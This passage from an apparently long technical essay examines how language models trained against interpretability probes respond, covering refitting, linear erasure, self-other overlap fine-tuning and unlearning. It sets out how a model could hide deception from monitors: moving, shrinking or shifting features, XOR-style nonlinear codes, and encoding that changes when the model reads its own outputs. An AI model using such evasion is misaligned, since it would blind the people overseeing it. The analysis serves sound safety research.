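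The other two probes supply the reward, one scoring retractions and the other corrections. Both read the frozen base model's activations on the new text. The total reward is the probe's score multiplied by the base model's verbal ratings of legibility and staying on topic. Retractions are easier than corrections because they only have to identify the mistake, so another term kept the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40. Training ran for 360 steps.

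On held-out questions, the complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. The reduction has three parts:

- 10 points came from the changed policy, which made fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from placing corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate.
- 13 points came from directly fixing individual claims.

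Only the first part comes from the trained model alone. This gain is somewhat surprising because the reward depended only on the model's responses to flagged claims, not on its original answers. The other two parts require the probes to keep running after training, and the full 58 percent also requires the model to write 32 versions of each correction so that the probes can choose the best.

Much of the benefit did not require training on the reward. The original Gemma hallucinated about 31 percent less when the same probes flagged its claims and its own corrections were inserted into its answers. Prasad and colleagues attribute 24.9 points of this reduction to the effect of corrections on later text. Training on the reward and choosing among 32 versions therefore added about 27 points together, which is substantial but much less than the headline figure.

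The model's answers contained an average of 63.4 checkable claims without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The main weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the results. A mistake that Gemini makes consistently would pass into the probes, then into the model, and would be graded as a success. The team audited the labels by hand, but the results still come from a company testing its own method on one model.

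The cost saving is easier to accept. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818, against an estimated $344,064 for having Gemini check every correction with web search. This matches the ninetyfold saving mentioned earlier. Goodfire's web page gives a cost of roughly $2,500 for the whole 360-step run, so the two figures must have been calculated differently.

### Whether the reward probes still worked afterwards

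Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes would still work on the trained model. They had the probes choose the best of 32 versions of each correction, once using the frozen copy's activations and once using the trained model's. The shares of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same, so a company can run the finished system without keeping the original model in memory. The result is also evidence, from one seed, that training had not disrupted the features the probes read.

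The experiment cannot support Goodfire's broader conclusion that changing behavior was far easier for the model than changing its representations. Because the reward was read from a frozen copy, a change in representation alone earned no reward, so training did not favor such a change, however easy it was. Comparing the two would require a reward read from the live model, as in Wong and colleagues' runs, where scores on identical text did fall.

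The test would also miss a change that raised or lowered every probe score by the same amount, as in the toy model's shifted version, because choosing the best of 32 candidates depends only on how the probe ranks them. Comparing the scores on identical text would reveal such a change. Goodfire describes the result as "only a first data point", which is about right.

Probes that read a frozen copy can still overrate some text, and a different measurement is more informative about this danger. Using the original Gemma, Prasad and colleagues had the probes select from increasing numbers of versions of each correction, up to 256. The success rate, as graded by Gemini, kept rising, and at 256 versions it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma chose by rating its own corrections in words. If the probes had serious blind spots, the success rate should at some point have fallen as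 they selected bad corrections with high scores. However, selecting among finished samples puts less optimization pressure on the probes than training does, and this test would miss any blind spot that the probes share with Gemini.

A frozen copy led to evasion in Cundy and Gleave's experiment but apparently not in Goodfire's, most likely because of what the rest of the reward favored. Cundy and Gleave's simulated labelers liked lies, so an honest answer earned half the reward of an undetected lie. In Goodfire's setup no other part of the reward favored a false correction over a true one, so the model could gain from a falsehood only where the probe made a mistake. Training was also short, and the ratings for legibility and relevance ruled out some of the stranger texts that might have exploited the probes. Prasad and colleagues say it is plausible that further optimization would change the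 result. A harder test would use the same frozen probes in a task where users reward confident answers, so that admitting a mistake lowers the model's reward.

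## Refitting the probe during training, or keeping some probes out of it

A frozen copy of the model gives a stable readout but misses any knowledge or intentions the model develops during further training. Engineers can instead read the model being trained and update the probe as the activations change.

### The refitting loop

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model for K steps with the current probe's score in the loss or the reward.
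2. Run labeled examples through the model as it now stands and record the activations.
3. Refit the probe to these activations and their labels.
4. Return to step 1 with the new probe.

(K is a number of training steps here, not the cost of re-encoding.) In the toy model, the moved, shrunk and shifted versions lower the score only until the next refit, when the new probe separates deception from honesty again. The new probe fails only in the deleted version, because there is no signal left to detect.

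If K, the number of steps between refits, is too large, the probe is out of date for most of the run. Suppose the model needs 20 steps to relocate a feature. With K = 100, the penalty acts on the feature for only 20 of every 100 steps, whereas with K = 10 the probe is refitted while the feature is still moving. The right value also depends on how fast the model changes without any penalty. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, but the probes that Tsatsos trained on base models and applied to fine-tuned ones lost almost no performance.

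Refitting does not always require new labels. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refitted its probes after every model update (K = 1), using the same 1,500 labeled texts each time, half of them harmful. Instructions for building a bomb remain harmful however the model changes, so only the activations had to be recomputed. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* repairs probes without any labels by running the same text through both versions of the model and fitting a linear map plus a constant between the two sets of activations. This restored the old probes' performance in all nine cases, although those probes had degraded because of drift, not a penalty.

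Refitting a probe for lies is harder, because a text labeled honest may become a lie if training changes what the model believes. Old texts also lack examples of new forms of deception the model learns during training. Wong and colleagues' probe missed most of the fabrications that emerged during reinforcement learning, and refitting it to the old data would not have fixed that.

Refitting the probe on the model's current outputs requires new labels each time. A run of 360 steps, as long as Goodfire's, would need 18,000 labels if the probe were refit every 10 steps (K = 10) with 500 new labels per refit. A developer who can label 18,000 current outputs as truthful or lying could also use those labels directly as rewards. Refitting with new labels makes sense mainly when a developer can check a sample of the outputs but not all of them. It also gets harder as training succeeds, because the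 model produces fewer lies to label.

### When the probe updates at every step

At K = 1 the loop comes close to a game between two learners, which researchers usually write as

min over θ, max over w: L_task(θ) − λL_probe(θ, w).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, w for the probe's weights and L_probe for the probe's classification loss. Training adjusts w to lower L_probe, and adjusts θ to improve the model's task performance and raise L_probe. A solution is a saddle point, where changing w alone or θ alone can't further improve the objective for those weights. This differs slightly from a penalty on p, because the model's objective rewards anything that raises L_probe, including the probe classifying harmless text as harmful.

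Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, used the same adversarial setup to make a classifier trained on labeled data from one source, such as film reviews, work on unlabeled data from another, such as book reviews. A second classifier predicted which source each example came from, and the network learned features that made this prediction as hard as possible. Their gradient reversal layer passes activations forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so a single backward pass trains the second classifier to detect the source and the layers below it to hide the source.

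Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether a feature hidden in this way is gone. They trained a small recurrent network on 166,000 tweets to predict whether the author had used a positive or a negative emoji. Half of the tweets were in African-American English and half in Standard American English, a rough proxy for the author's race. The task did not require this attribute, but a classifier fitted to the finished network's activations recovered it 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

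They then trained the network against an adversary, a classifier with one hidden layer that tried to recover race from the activations. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 percent, so the attribute seemed to have disappeared. But when they stopped training the network and fitted a new classifier of the same design to the same tweets, it reached 56.0 percent. On 166,000 tweets not used in the training, it reached 59.7 percent.

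A likely reason for the gap is that the adversary trains on a network that keeps changing, while the fresh classifier trains on a fixed one. Restarting the adversary from new random weights every few passes, which is close to periodic refitting, worked no better than the other attempts. Using five adversaries at once lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8 percent, but using two gave 57.4 percent, which was worse than using one. Raising λ to 5 reduced accuracy on the emoji task itself to chance.

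A probe's failure during training is therefore poor evidence that the feature has gone. The experiment also shows how hard it is to make a feature unreadable, even on purpose. The training pressure cut the fresh classifier's margin over guessing by more than half, from 14.5 points to 6.0, but never eliminated it. These were small networks from 2018, and the tweets carried information about race in their spelling, slang and grammar. A feature tied to fewer cues might be easier to erase.

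### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method of the same name for deleting a concept from activations, proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant if and only if every class has the same mean activation. This is the endpoint of training a model against a linear probe that is repeatedly refitted. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. For a convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, a linear predictor's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's mean. If the means coincide, the predictor can do no better than if every example sat at that one point. With two equally common classes, the lowest possible logistic loss is log 2, or about 0.69, which the predictor reaches with all its weights at zero.

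LEACE makes the means equal by editing the activations, without training the network:

1. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions.
2. It removes the part that correlates with the concept, which for a yes-or-no concept is a single direction.
3. It undoes the rescaling.

Among all affine edits (a linear map plus a constant) that equalize the means, this one changes the activations least on average. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another method, RLACE, which looks for an edit by playing out the game between a linear predictor and a restricted linear map.

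*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not extend to AUC, because a linear score can still be informative by that measure when the class means are equal. Suppose that along some direction every honest statement scores 0, while 90 percent of lies score 1 and the other 10 percent score −9. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the theorem applies, and logistic regression gives this direction no weight because the lies at −9 would add too much to the loss. Yet ranking statements by this score gives an AUC of 0.9, and a cutoff at 0.5 classifies 95 percent of a balanced set correctly. Some direction may therefore still separate the classes even when a refitted logistic probe performs at chance.

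An edit of this kind also holds only while the network's weights stay fixed, because with further training the layers below can learn to encode the concept again along another direction.

### A code that no linear probe reads

A network can still encode a concept nonlinearly when its mean activations are the same for both values of the concept. For example, suppose two hidden units a and b each take the value 0 or 1, and the concept c is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

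| a | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

If all four rows are equally common, both classes have mean (0.5, 0.5), and every linear score has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A cutoff on a + b can classify three of the four rows correctly, but logistic regression converges to zero weights instead. The next layer of the network can compute c exactly with two ReLU units, since ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) = c. The model could therefore continue to deceive while every refitted logistic probe fails to detect it.

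A model could build such a code from any irrelevant yes-or-no fact r about the input, such as whether the sentence has an even number of words. Unit a would store r, and unit b would store c when r is 0 and the opposite of c when r is 1. Neither unit alone would reveal anything about c.

But reaching this code is harder than rotating a feature. If the model gradually reverses b for inputs with r = 1, it passes a point where b is 0.5 whether c is 0 or 1. At that point the model can't recover c on half of its inputs, so its task loss rises. It could avoid this increase by building the new code in spare units before fading out the old one, but a penalty on a linear probe's score gives no reward for starting to build it. It is an open question whether gradient descent would find the code.

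The underlying problem is that the rest of the network can extract more information from the activations than the probe can. Ganin and colleagues' guarantee requires the classifier that predicts the source to be at least as expressive as the one that uses the features. A linear probe in the middle of a language model is far less expressive than the many nonlinear layers above it that use the same activations.

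A tester can respond with a nonlinear probe, but its successes are harder to interpret. Lee and Kondor caution that if a probe can approximate any function, a good score may come from the probe's power and not from the representation. For example, a large enough probe given activations that encode a whole sentence might compute that the sentence is false, even if the model never did.

### Refitting on language models

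The best evidence about refitting in language models comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, whose frozen probes failed in the way described earlier. The paper compares those frozen probes with probes refitted from their previous weights after each of up to 50 model updates, and with probes refitted from scratch each time. The table gives results for a single linear probe. Harmfulness is the StrongREJECT score on 40 new harmful requests, and AUC is measured after training, using a fresh linear probe at its best layer.

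| Probe during training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: AUC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Updated from previous weights | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Fitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Refitting made a nearly useless penalty effective, and probes could still detect harmfulness about as well as before. DPO on 750 pairs of answers from the same source reached only 0.15 on Mistral and 0.52 on Llama, so the probe penalty achieved more with a similar number of labeled texts. The refitted probes' direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, which suggests that the feature's direction changed a lot. Some of that rotation may be fitting noise, since Wehner and Fritz's probes of a single unchanged model differed from each other by almost as much.

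The models became less harmful, but they explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests. More often they steered toward something harmless, pretended to comply, or produced broken text, such as a numbered list with nothing after the numbers. Broken text made up a large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, and it scores well because it is useless to a criminal. The penalty only discouraged harmful responses and did not reward any particular alternative. The change was also easy to undo. In one test, fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness score of a Llama model trained against 16 nonlinear probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama, with its normal safety training, scored 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

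The results for honesty look better. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and then pressed it to contradict beliefs it had stated. The share of answers consistent with those beliefs rose from 47 percent to 63 percent with one linear probe per layer and to 75 percent with several, and the answers remained coherent. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts they report results on.

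The main weakness of all these runs is that nothing rewarded the bad behavior. Only the probes pushed the models to change, and the KL penalty covered only ordinary, harmless exchanges. The models could therefore stop giving harmful answers with almost no penalty, so training put little pressure on them to encode those answers in a way the probes couldn't detect. Refitting would face a much harder test in a reward-hacking environment, where the hack earns as much reward as a real solution.

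### Whether refitting is worse than a frozen probe

The general objection to such training predates these experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses. Zvi Mowshowitz gave the practice its nickname in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* interprets that essay as a categorical rule against using interpretability signals in training.

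Nanda rejects the blanket rule, but he is more worried about refitting than about frozen probes. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that after training against a frozen probe, one can probably fit a new probe to the finished model. If the probe is instead replaced during training, say every 100 steps, training stops rewarding the model for moving the feature and starts rewarding it for being hard to probe at all. He adds that refitting would, unfortunately, probably make the technique more effective.

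A commenter under the essay set out three possible outcomes of a penalty:

- The model changes its behavior and leaves its representations alone.
- The model moves the feature, but a refitted probe can still find it.
- The model hides the feature from refitted probes too.

Nanda accepts the gamble at the start of training but not after the second outcome has occurred. The commenter saw no reason for the difference, arguing that a model that has moved a feature once may well move it again, but that if the feature stayed linearly readable the first time, it probably will the next time too. Nanda answered that repeatedly refitting the probe puts much more pressure on the model to stop representing the feature in a linearly readable way, and that eventually it will.

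The risk of ending in an unreadable code accumulates over refits, even though the commenter is right that one relocation is weak evidence of whether the next will be unreadable. If each refit had an independent 1 percent chance of producing such a code, the chance of getting one would be about 30 percent in a run with 36 refits and 95 percent in a run with 300. Nobody knows the true figure, and it may not stay constant, since each refit removes easy ways to evade the probe and leaves the model with harder ones.

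The limited evidence favors the commenter, at least for short runs. Harmfulness and dishonesty remained linearly readable after up to fifty refits, and *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* found the same for toxicity without refitting. However, when the researchers fitted the probe from scratch after every update, harmfulness became harder to read in some of the later layers, which did not happen in the other runs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a more severe loss under an objective that pulled activations toward what a probe could reconstruct from them. This erased the rest of the activations' content, and freshly fitted probes lost accuracy too.

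A developer who follows Nanda's preference and puts a frozen probe in the loss to help later audits gets a model that is easy to audit but still does most of what the penalty was meant to stop.

### Keeping some readouts out of training

A developer can leave some probes out of training and use them only to check the result, instead of refitting them as the feature changes. The commenter on Nanda's essay who warned that a clean reading may come from an obfuscated model considers such held-out probes the core of the debate.

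A held-out probe is more useful the less its mistakes overlap with the training probe's. Suppose each probe misses 10 of 100 lies, and 8 of those are the same. If training leaves only the 10 lies that the training probe misses, the held-out probe catches 2 of them. If the two probes' mistakes were unrelated, it would catch about 9. Two probes fitted to the same labels at the same layer are probably closer to the first case.

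A held-out probe also becomes less useful each time someone acts on its result. If a probe misses 5 percent of deceptive models, a team that retrains with a new seed after every failed check has a 64 percent chance of getting a deceptive model past it within 20 attempts, even though the probe was never used in a loss or reward.

Nanda doubts that there is much to protect yet, and he knows of no lie detector that he trusts. In February 2026, he described the interpretability checks in Anthropic's published model reports as experimental and not a basis for decisions, and he thought that probes for misuse were the only internal readouts with an important use. He also objects to treating a model's internals as one thing that training either breaks or leaves intact. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions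 about another model's activations. He expects the purpose of the training to matter too. Using a model's internals to train it to write tidier code should damage a lie detector less than using them to train it directly on deception.

Goodfire wants to make such training routine, and its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. Training tools run all the time, so they must use little compute. A test before release can use slower tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles or automated agents that investigate a model at length. The essay describes this approach as hypothetical so far and says its main weakness is that tools resting on the same assumption about how models represent things may all fail together. The refitting study does not settle the matter, because it checked its models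 with fresh linear probes, the same kind of tool that it had trained against.

The proposed division of tools is still untested, and Goodfire has an obvious interest in the answer, but the proposal is easy to test. Someone could train one model against linear probes and another without them, then compare how well an activation oracle detects known lies in each.

Developers already face a similar choice about written reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) discusses hiding a model's reasoning from the graders that score the model, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. Nanda instead concludes from this case that experiments are needed. Final answers and written reasoning are both text that a model produces, and only experiments could show that training on answers was acceptable while training on reasoning was harmful. He wants similar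 experiments on training with internals.

The commenter who stressed held-out detectors was more pessimistic, arguing that companies will assume a useful technique is safe until someone proves otherwise. In this commenter's account, Anthropic at first did train on written reasoning, and OpenAI had to publish a paper showing that this teaches models to hide their thoughts. The commenter expected companies to do the same with internals. Nanda replied that outsiders could easily run the experiments that reveal hidden representations, but that it would be harder to show that the broken tool had been worth keeping. That was easy to show for written reasoning, because anyone can read it.

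Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader also removes only the direct pressure on it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training on answers can still change the reasoning. Wong and colleagues saw a similar effect in activations, which shifted even though no gradient passed through the probe. A held-out probe is not part of the training objective, but the model it reads keeps changing, so the probe still needs occasional refitting and fresh labels to remain a valid test.

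## Anchoring the feature with labeled examples or an assigned location

Refitting a probe lets engineers track a feature after it has moved. They can also try to keep the feature from moving, either by adding a penalty for movement to the training objective or by choosing the feature's location before training.

### A price on moving the feature

The simplest anchor trains the model to keep a frozen probe accurate on contrast data, while the penalty lowers the same probe's score on the model's own outputs:

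L = L_task + λ × (probe score on the model's own outputs) + μ × (probe's classification loss on contrast data)

The classification loss is the logistic-regression loss, −log p for examples with the feature and −log(1 − p) for examples without it, but here it trains the model instead of the probe.

In the two-coordinate toy model, the probe scores 0.73 when the concept c is 1 and 0.27 when it is 0. Suppose half the contrast examples have c = 1, and so do all the penalized outputs. At the start, every contrast example has a classification loss of −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the model moves the concept to the second coordinate, the score for c = 1 drops to 0.27 and the penalty falls by 0.46λ. But the contrast examples with c = 1 now have a loss of −log 0.27 = 1.31 each, which raises the average by 0.5. Moving the concept saves 0.46λ and costs 0.5μ, so it stops paying once μ exceeds about 0.92λ. The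 other evasions have their own thresholds:

| Evasion | Saving | Cost | Stops paying when μ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 0.46λ | 0.50μ | 0.92λ |
| Shrunk to a tenth | 0.42λ | 0.43μ | 0.98λ |
| Shifted | 0.46λ | 0.37μ | 1.26λ |

Shifting costs least because it also lowers the scores of the examples without the concept, which the probe then classifies more confidently.

The thresholds apply to complete moves, and a partial move can still lower the sum of the penalty and the anchor. With μ = λ, that sum is 1.04λ in the original arrangement, 1.08λ if the whole concept moves and 1.00λ if half of it does. In this model, splitting the concept lowers the sum until μ exceeds 1.46λ. A very small shift always lowers it, because the probe's cutoff starts midway between the two classes, where the losses and gains on the contrast data cancel. With μ = 10λ, however, the best shift only lowers the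 score from 0.73 to about 0.71, so the anchor limits how far the feature moves but doesn't hold it completely still.

The anchor's main advantage is that it adds no loss for a model that stops deceiving but still recognizes deception in the contrast data. Raising μ increases the loss for re-encoding but not for honesty, so unlike raising λ, it can make honesty the lower-loss option. Deleting the feature also adds 0.5μ to the loss, so the anchor favors the best outcome for an auditor, in which the deception stops and the feature stays readable.

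All of this assumes that the model encodes the concept in the same way in the contrast data and in its own outputs. Let r be 1 when the model is processing its own output and 0 when it is processing a contrast example, and suppose the layer computes

h = ((1 − r)c, rc),

with output weights (1, 1). The output is still c, so the model deceives as before. On the contrast data the concept sits in the first coordinate, where the probe reads it perfectly well. On the model's own outputs it sits in the second, and the probe scores 0.27. This arrangement saves 0.46λ and costs nothing on the contrast data, however large μ is.

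A language model would not have to learn much to compute r. The readings of Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector already depended on who had written the text, even before any training pressure was applied. Adding self-written replies to the labeled data helped there and should help here too, because contrast data that resemble the model's current outputs are harder for it to distinguish from those outputs. But the outputs change during training, so the contrast data would need fresh labels from time to time. A precaution that takes less labeling is to label a small sample of the model's own outputs and compare the probe's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the contrast data, treating a growing difference as a warning.

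A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* suggested refitting the probe constantly and passing the gradient through the refitting as well. For example, the probe could always be the difference of means between the current activations of the two classes of contrast data. If the concept rotates, the probe rotates with it and the score stays the same. The gradient accounts for the probe's movement, so it does not reward rotating the concept. This scheme doesn't need to tie the feature to a fixed location, but the gap between the contrast data and the model's own outputs remains.

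### Pairs of prompts in place of a probe

Some objectives use no probe and instead specify the desired change by comparing two activations. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations for two matched inputs, the loss is the squared distance ‖h₁ − h₂‖². Rotating the whole space, swapping two coordinates or adding the same constant to every activation leaves this distance unchanged, so most of the relocations in the toy model would not lower the loss. Shrinking the activations still would, since dividing them all by 10 cuts the squared distance to a hundredth.

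The best-known example is self-other overlap fine-tuning, inspired by brain-imaging studies in which unusually altruistic people showed more similar responses to their own distress and to other people's. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at the company AE Studio applied the idea to language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In the first prompt of one pair, the model has the goal of stealing an item and must answer which room it would suggest to itself. In the second, Bob has that goal and the model must answer which room it would suggest to him.

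Each training step runs both prompts through the model and measures the mean squared difference between the attention outputs at one layer, such as layer 19 of Mistral-7B. Gradient descent reduces this difference by adjusting small matrices added to the attention weights. The language-model experiments used no other loss term, and the training data did not contain the right answers.

In the test, the model shares a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one, which both of them want to steal. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the researchers count it as deception if the model recommends the room with the cheap one. They fine-tuned each model with five random seeds and tested every result on 250 versions of the scenario, with objects and rooms that were absent from the training prompts. Two further scenarios, a treasure hunt and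 an escape from a locked room, tested how far the change carried over. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers:

| Model | Burglar, before | Burglar, asked to be honest | Burglar, after | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

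Before fine-tuning, all three models deceived in at least 98 percent of the treasure hunts and escape rooms. The two larger models therefore generalized well, while Mistral hardly changed in the treasure hunt. Fine-tuning had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Mistral stayed at 7.3, Gemma fell from 8.8 to 8.4, and CalmeRys fell from 9.0 to 8.5.

The starting rates depend heavily on wording. Mistral started at 86 percent when the burglar was named Oliver, and at 40 percent when the researchers changed the name, the objective and the question together. The abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS website reports a different fall for Mistral, from 95.2 to 15.9 percent. The drop is large in every version, but Mistral's exact rates are a poor measure of how deceptive it is in general.

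It is less clear that greater overlap caused the drop in deception. The average difference between self and other activations across the feedforward layers fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys. It did not change in Gemma, although deception fell by 91 points. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured Gemma's attention layers and found a drop from 11 to 7.7. This was a reasonable place to look, since the loss acted on an attention layer, but they chose it after the planned measurement had shown no change.

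A simpler explanation is that the model learned to answer Bob's question the way it would answer its own. Someone who wants to steal a painting and asks himself which room to go to will name the room with the painting. Giving Bob the same answer means telling him the truth. The training prompts also closely resemble the test, since both involve stealing and choosing a room. If the model's honesty depends on this resemblance, it might not extend to lies with a different structure, such as flattery.

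The most common objection is that an assistant must keep its own wants separate from the user's to be helpful. If a user wants coffee, the assistant should fetch one for the user, not for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues tested a related ability, keeping track of what Bob believes when he and the model have seen an object in different places. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent in the two smaller models and fell to 95 percent in CalmeRys. This suggests that the models can still track another person's beliefs, but it doesn't test whether they confuse the user's wants with their own. The researchers also propose extending the method to the preferences of the AI and its user, where this confusion would be worst.

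Another objection is that later training on ordinary rewards may undo the overlap, because it would correct the overlap as an error. Suppose overlap leads an agent to assign a value of 2 to Joe eating a cookie, but the agent gets a reward of 0 when Joe eats it. If each such experience closes a tenth of the gap between the predicted value and the reward, the value falls to 0.7 after ten cookies and to 0.01 after fifty. To prevent this, the overlap term would have to stay in the objective, or something else would have to preserve the overlap.

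Carauleanu and colleagues did keep the term active against an opposing reward, in a small reinforcement-learning environment. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent doesn't, so it follows the blue one. The researchers trained a deceptive blue agent by rewarding it for luring the red agent to the wrong landmark, and then fine-tuned it for 10,000 episodes with the deceptive reward still in place. The added loss had two parts:

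loss = MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_current, v_baseline),

where MSE is the mean squared difference. The second part keeps the agent's velocity close to that of the deceptive agent it started from, to preserve its abilities. Even so, the fine-tuned agent behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

"Self" and "other" have a narrow meaning here. A_self comes from an observation in which the red agent is out of sight, and A_other from the same observation with the red agent in view. An agent for which the two match ignores the red agent, so it can neither lure nor help it. The measure separated deceptive from honest agents with at least 94 percent accuracy, but in this environment only the deceptive agent had any use for the red agent's location.

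*Artificial Empathy* (2026), which also draws on theories of how people understand each other, describes the method as "primarily intuition-driven" and notes that it depends on correctly identifying the representations of self and other. Using matched prompts means assuming that the difference between their activations is the self-other distinction, but it may also include the difference between the words "you" and "Bob".

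### Targets from a frozen copy

A frozen copy can also supply the target. To make a model lose a harmful ability, engineers push its activations on harmful text away from those of the frozen copy and hold its activations on harmless text close to them. One form of the loss is

L = max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + γ‖h − h₀‖² on harmless text,

where h₀ is the frozen copy's activation and γ sets the balance. The harmless half works as an anchor, while the harmful half specifies only where the activation should not be. In the toy model, a harmful text with h₀ = (1, 0) can move to h = (0, 1), which reduces the cosine to zero. With output weights (1, 1), the model still behaves exactly as before.

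Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) avoids this escape by pulling the activations on harmful text toward a randomly chosen direction. If texts with different meanings all map to the same vector, later layers can't tell them apart. However, earlier layers may still hold the knowledge, and further training can make it usable again. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tested RMU on a small model trained on children's stories, trying to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. RMU raised the model's loss on those stories more than any other method they tried, but retraining on 64 such stories undid most of the effect.

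### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

All of these objectives begin with a location where the model already represents the feature. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, assign the location in advance. One layer has a single unit for each listed concept, such as the color of a bird's wings. Training adds a classification loss for every unit, and later layers receive only these units' outputs. A rule can therefore specify unit 2 before training, because the labels force that unit to represent the chosen concept in every run.

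Everything must pass through the bottleneck, so a model can't carry the concept around it, but it can still hide extra information in the units' values. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a language model had one unit for politeness and another for deception, and a developer penalized the deception unit. The model could set the politeness unit to 0.90 for polite honest replies and 0.99 for polite deceptive ones. Both values count as polite, and if half the polite replies are deceptive, the average loss on that unit is only about 0.05 higher than if it were always 0.99. The next layer could recover deception exactly by computing (p − 0.90)/0.09, where p is the politeness unit's value. Rounding every unit to 0 or 1 would prevent this, but it would also discard legitimate information about how strongly each concept is present.

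*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) cites a 2021 study which found that the units in such models may not correspond to meaningful features of the input, despite their labels. The original design also needs a label for every concept on every example, and the model can use only the listed concepts. Later versions need fewer labels, but a list of named concepts could hardly cover everything a general-purpose language model has learned.

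### Reserving a direction

Fraser and Wielopolski fix the locations of a few concepts and leave the model free to arrange the rest. They worked with autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, and trained them on colors. Each color's three numbers (red, green and blue) became a vector z of length 1 with four or five entries. For a handful of colors labeled "red", they added the anchor term

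1 − z·v,

where v = (1, 0, 0, 0) is a direction they had picked beforehand. The term is zero when z points exactly along v. Another term, for all colors, discouraged the vectors from crowding together.

About 83 labeled examples out of 96,064 (0.09 percent), some deliberately mislabeled, were enough to put red where the researchers wanted it in all 60 training runs. Similar colors settled around it without labels of their own. When the researchers projected out the red direction in the model they judged best, the reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 they expected if the network produced gray instead. The errors for lime, purple and cyan did not change.

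Permanently removing red was harder. Setting the weights into and out of the first entry to zero ruined red, but it also raised the error for cyan by 0.34. Cyan, the opposite of red, had probably settled at the negative end of the same entry, since the anchor had brought red there without keeping other concepts out. Adding a repulsion term that pushed all colors away from the red entry fixed this, and removing the entry then damaged red without affecting cyan. Removal was still less reliable than projection. A measure of how selectively it affected colors close to red averaged 0.86 across the 60 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.95 and 0.02 for projection.

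These results make it plausible that developers could use very few labels to reserve a place for a concept. They don't show that the concept would stay there under a penalty, because nothing in the training pushed the network to represent red elsewhere. The bottleneck was also the only route from input to output, whereas a transformer's residual connections carry information past any single layer. Fraser and Wielopolski list as an open question whether a model would bypass the anchor this way.

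A single direction may also be too small to capture a concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) searched a language model's activations for the direction that most strongly promotes words related to a given concept, and repeated the search in different contexts. The directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular in early layers and more similar in later ones, but in most models their cosine stayed below 0.2. That is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The low similarity suggests that a concept like deception may need a reserved subspace of several dimensions. Fraser and Wielopolski's method allows this, and they used it to hold all vivid colors in the plane of the first two entries.

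### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues assign locations without adding a term to the loss. In gradient routing, the developer chooses for each kind of data which parts of the network may learn from it. A mask m, with one number for every entry of a layer's activation, controls this:

h′ = m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h),

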